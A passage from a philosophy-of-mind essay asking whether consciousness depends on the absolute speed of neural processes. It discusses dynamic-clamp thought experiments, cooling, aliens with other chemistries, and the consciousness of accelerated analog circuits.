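The relative-rate claim is easier to test, because changing the ratios between rates in a brain usually changes its behaviour. Klatzmann and Doerig want predictions of the form "when this feature is absent there is no consciousness, and when it is present there is". A prediction about ratios might be that people stop seeing a briefly flashed word when inhibitory currents last more than eight times as long as fast excitatory ones. Experiments with cooling and anaesthesia don't establish a threshold like this, because both change too many things at once.

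If an experiment found a threshold, the ratio might matter in itself or only because it affects which neurons fire and when. Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing how fast one type of channel closes while keeping the firing the same.

A technique called the dynamic clamp could do this in single cells. An electrode measures a neuron's voltage, a computer calculates what current a chosen channel would pass at that voltage, and the electrode delivers the current, thousands of times a second. Suppose a drug makes GABA-A currents decay over 12.45 milliseconds instead of 8.3. The total charge is the peak current multiplied by the decay time, so reducing the peak by a third keeps the total the same. The timing still differs. After 20 milliseconds, the remaining current is

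0.67 × *e*^(−20/12.45) ≈ 0.13

of the original peak, compared with 0.09 without the drug. The computer would have to cancel this difference from moment to moment. If it succeeded, the neuron would fire exactly as before, although its channels closed more slowly.

If researchers did this throughout the brain, the muscles would receive the same signals and the person would give the same reports, so the experiment would be as uninformative as the chip implant. Doing it in one region, such as part of the visual cortex, would be more useful because the rest of the brain would be free to respond. If the person's reports changed, the slower channels must be affecting the rest of the brain through something other than spikes, such as electric fields or chemicals. If the reports stayed the same, the channels' speed might not matter beyond its effect on firing, or it might matter in a way that no report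 could reveal.

The dynamic clamp currently works on only a few cells at a time, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands. It also replaces the flow of chloride ions through a GABA-A channel with current from an electrode, so someone who holds the process claim could attribute any change in experience to this substitution rather than to the change in speed.

Researchers could also try to change the speed and restore the ratios. In a patient who has lost consciousness at a body temperature of 28 °C, gates with a Q10 of 2.3 open and close about 2.1 times more slowly than at 37 °C, while the membrane's capacitance hardly changes. Suppose drugs could reduce the currents through the membrane until it also charged 2.1 times more slowly, and correct the other ratios in the same way. If the patient woke up and talked slowly, this would show that disrupted ratios explain why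 cold people stop responding, and the effect of cold would no longer look like evidence for a minimum speed.

A defender of the absolute-rate claim could still maintain it after this result by saying that the patient was talking without experiencing anything. If the patient didn't wake up, that wouldn't prove the claim either, since the researchers might have got a ratio wrong. In practice they would get many wrong, because no combination of drugs could adjust every current in a living brain so precisely.

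### Reasons that don't come from tests

A naturalist can reply that a claim may be true even if no report could confirm it. Klatzmann and Doerig agree that a Type A view "could be true", but they think it is of no use to science. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) goes further, arguing that it is inconsistent to treat two systems differently when all the empirical evidence about them is the same. But it acknowledges that someone who already believes consciousness requires biology could explain the same evidence differently.

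Scientists in other fields accept claims about things they can't observe when a well-tested theory implies them. Physicists use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole, which nobody outside can see, because the theory has passed tests elsewhere. Similarly, if a theory of consciousness explained ordinary human experience, we might trust what it implies about the patient with the chip. This is a good defense of the process claim, but it helps the absolute-rate claim less because human brains all run at nearly the same speed. A theory that requires a current to last 43 milliseconds would explain ordinary human experience about as well as one that requires it to last 330 times as long as sodium gating.

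Another strategy De Weerd describes is to show that a biological property explains a feature that every experience must have. Milinkovic and Aru, for example, think that the brain's inseparable scales help to explain why experience is unified. If they are right, and if all experience must be unified, a system without inseparable scales can't be conscious. But it is hard to establish that all experience must be unified, since a machine might have experiences that aren't.

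Someone could use this strategy to defend a speed requirement. Experience seems to cover a short stretch of time rather than a single instant, which is why we can hear a melody and not just one note after another. Schwitzgebel lists this among the features that might be essential to consciousness, and estimates that the stretch lasts from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. A slow current in the brain might explain that duration, but the feature to be explained is that several notes seem to belong together. If the whole brain and the melody were sped up by the same factor, the current and the notes would shorten equally, so just as many notes would fall within the stretch.

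### Aliens at other speeds

Schwitzgebel argues that biological naturalists who think computers can't match what conscious animals do must identify an ability that consciousness requires and show that ordinary computers couldn't achieve it, even at the level of a frog. Others hold that a computer might match the animal but lack some low-level process that consciousness requires. This resembles a Type A view, although such a process could also change how a brain handles information without changing its broad behaviour.

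One of Schwitzgebel's two objections to this low-level version is that it implies consciousness makes no important difference to learning, planning or communication, since an unconscious system could do all of these equally well. The objection applies even more strongly to the absolute-rate claim, because the sped-up brain matches the original in fine detail as well as in outline.

The other objection comes from imagining aliens, and Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, develop it in three steps:

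1. The universe has contained, or will contain, at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

The first step requires only one such species per billion galaxies. The second relies on the many chemistries that might support life. Some researchers have proposed life in liquid methane or ammonia, or life in sulphuric acid that uses silicon alongside carbon. The third relies on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican principle of consciousness, which is that we shouldn't assume without evidence that we are special among sophisticated species. If only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be one of the conscious ones.

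Pober and Schwitzgebel's reasoning about materials also bears on speed. The rate of a chemical reaction is roughly proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. With a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, a reaction at −180 °C, where methane is liquid, would be more than 10¹⁹ times slower than at body temperature. Life in methane would need reactions with barriers of about 15 kilojoules per mole to match our speed. It might have them, but it would be surprising if every alien chemistry ran at exactly our pace, so if experience required that pace, we would again be suspiciously lucky.

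This extension needs caution because evolution may push sophisticated species towards similar speeds, since they all have to react to moving objects. Even on Saturn's moon Titan, where gravity is about a seventh as strong as on Earth, a stone takes about 1.2 seconds to fall a metre, compared with about 0.45 seconds on Earth. If conscious species run at similar speeds for this reason, our speed isn't a matter of luck. The argument therefore makes an exact speed requirement implausible but has little bearing on a brain that runs a thousand times faster. Aliens would also differ from us in much more than speed, so even a conscious one wouldn't show what speed contributes.

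When the physicist Freeman Dyson considered whether life could survive in an ever colder universe, he assumed that a creature could live more slowly as it cooled and still have the same experiences. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* notes that this hypothesis allows the mechanisms of consciousness to be rescaled but not changed. Because Dyson assumed that absolute speed makes no difference to experience, his hypothesis isn't evidence for that claim.

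Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what the alien argument implies for computer chips. Pober would assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can. Schwitzgebel is more open to conscious chips, because he sees no obvious place to draw the line once we accept that other materials can support consciousness.

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* argues that we shouldn't extend the assumption that behaviorally sophisticated aliens are conscious to machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. An accelerated analog circuit isn't such a mimic, since its designers copied how neurons work rather than how conscious creatures talk or behave. But the Copernican principle doesn't apply to existing circuits, because they lack complex goals, communication and cooperation.
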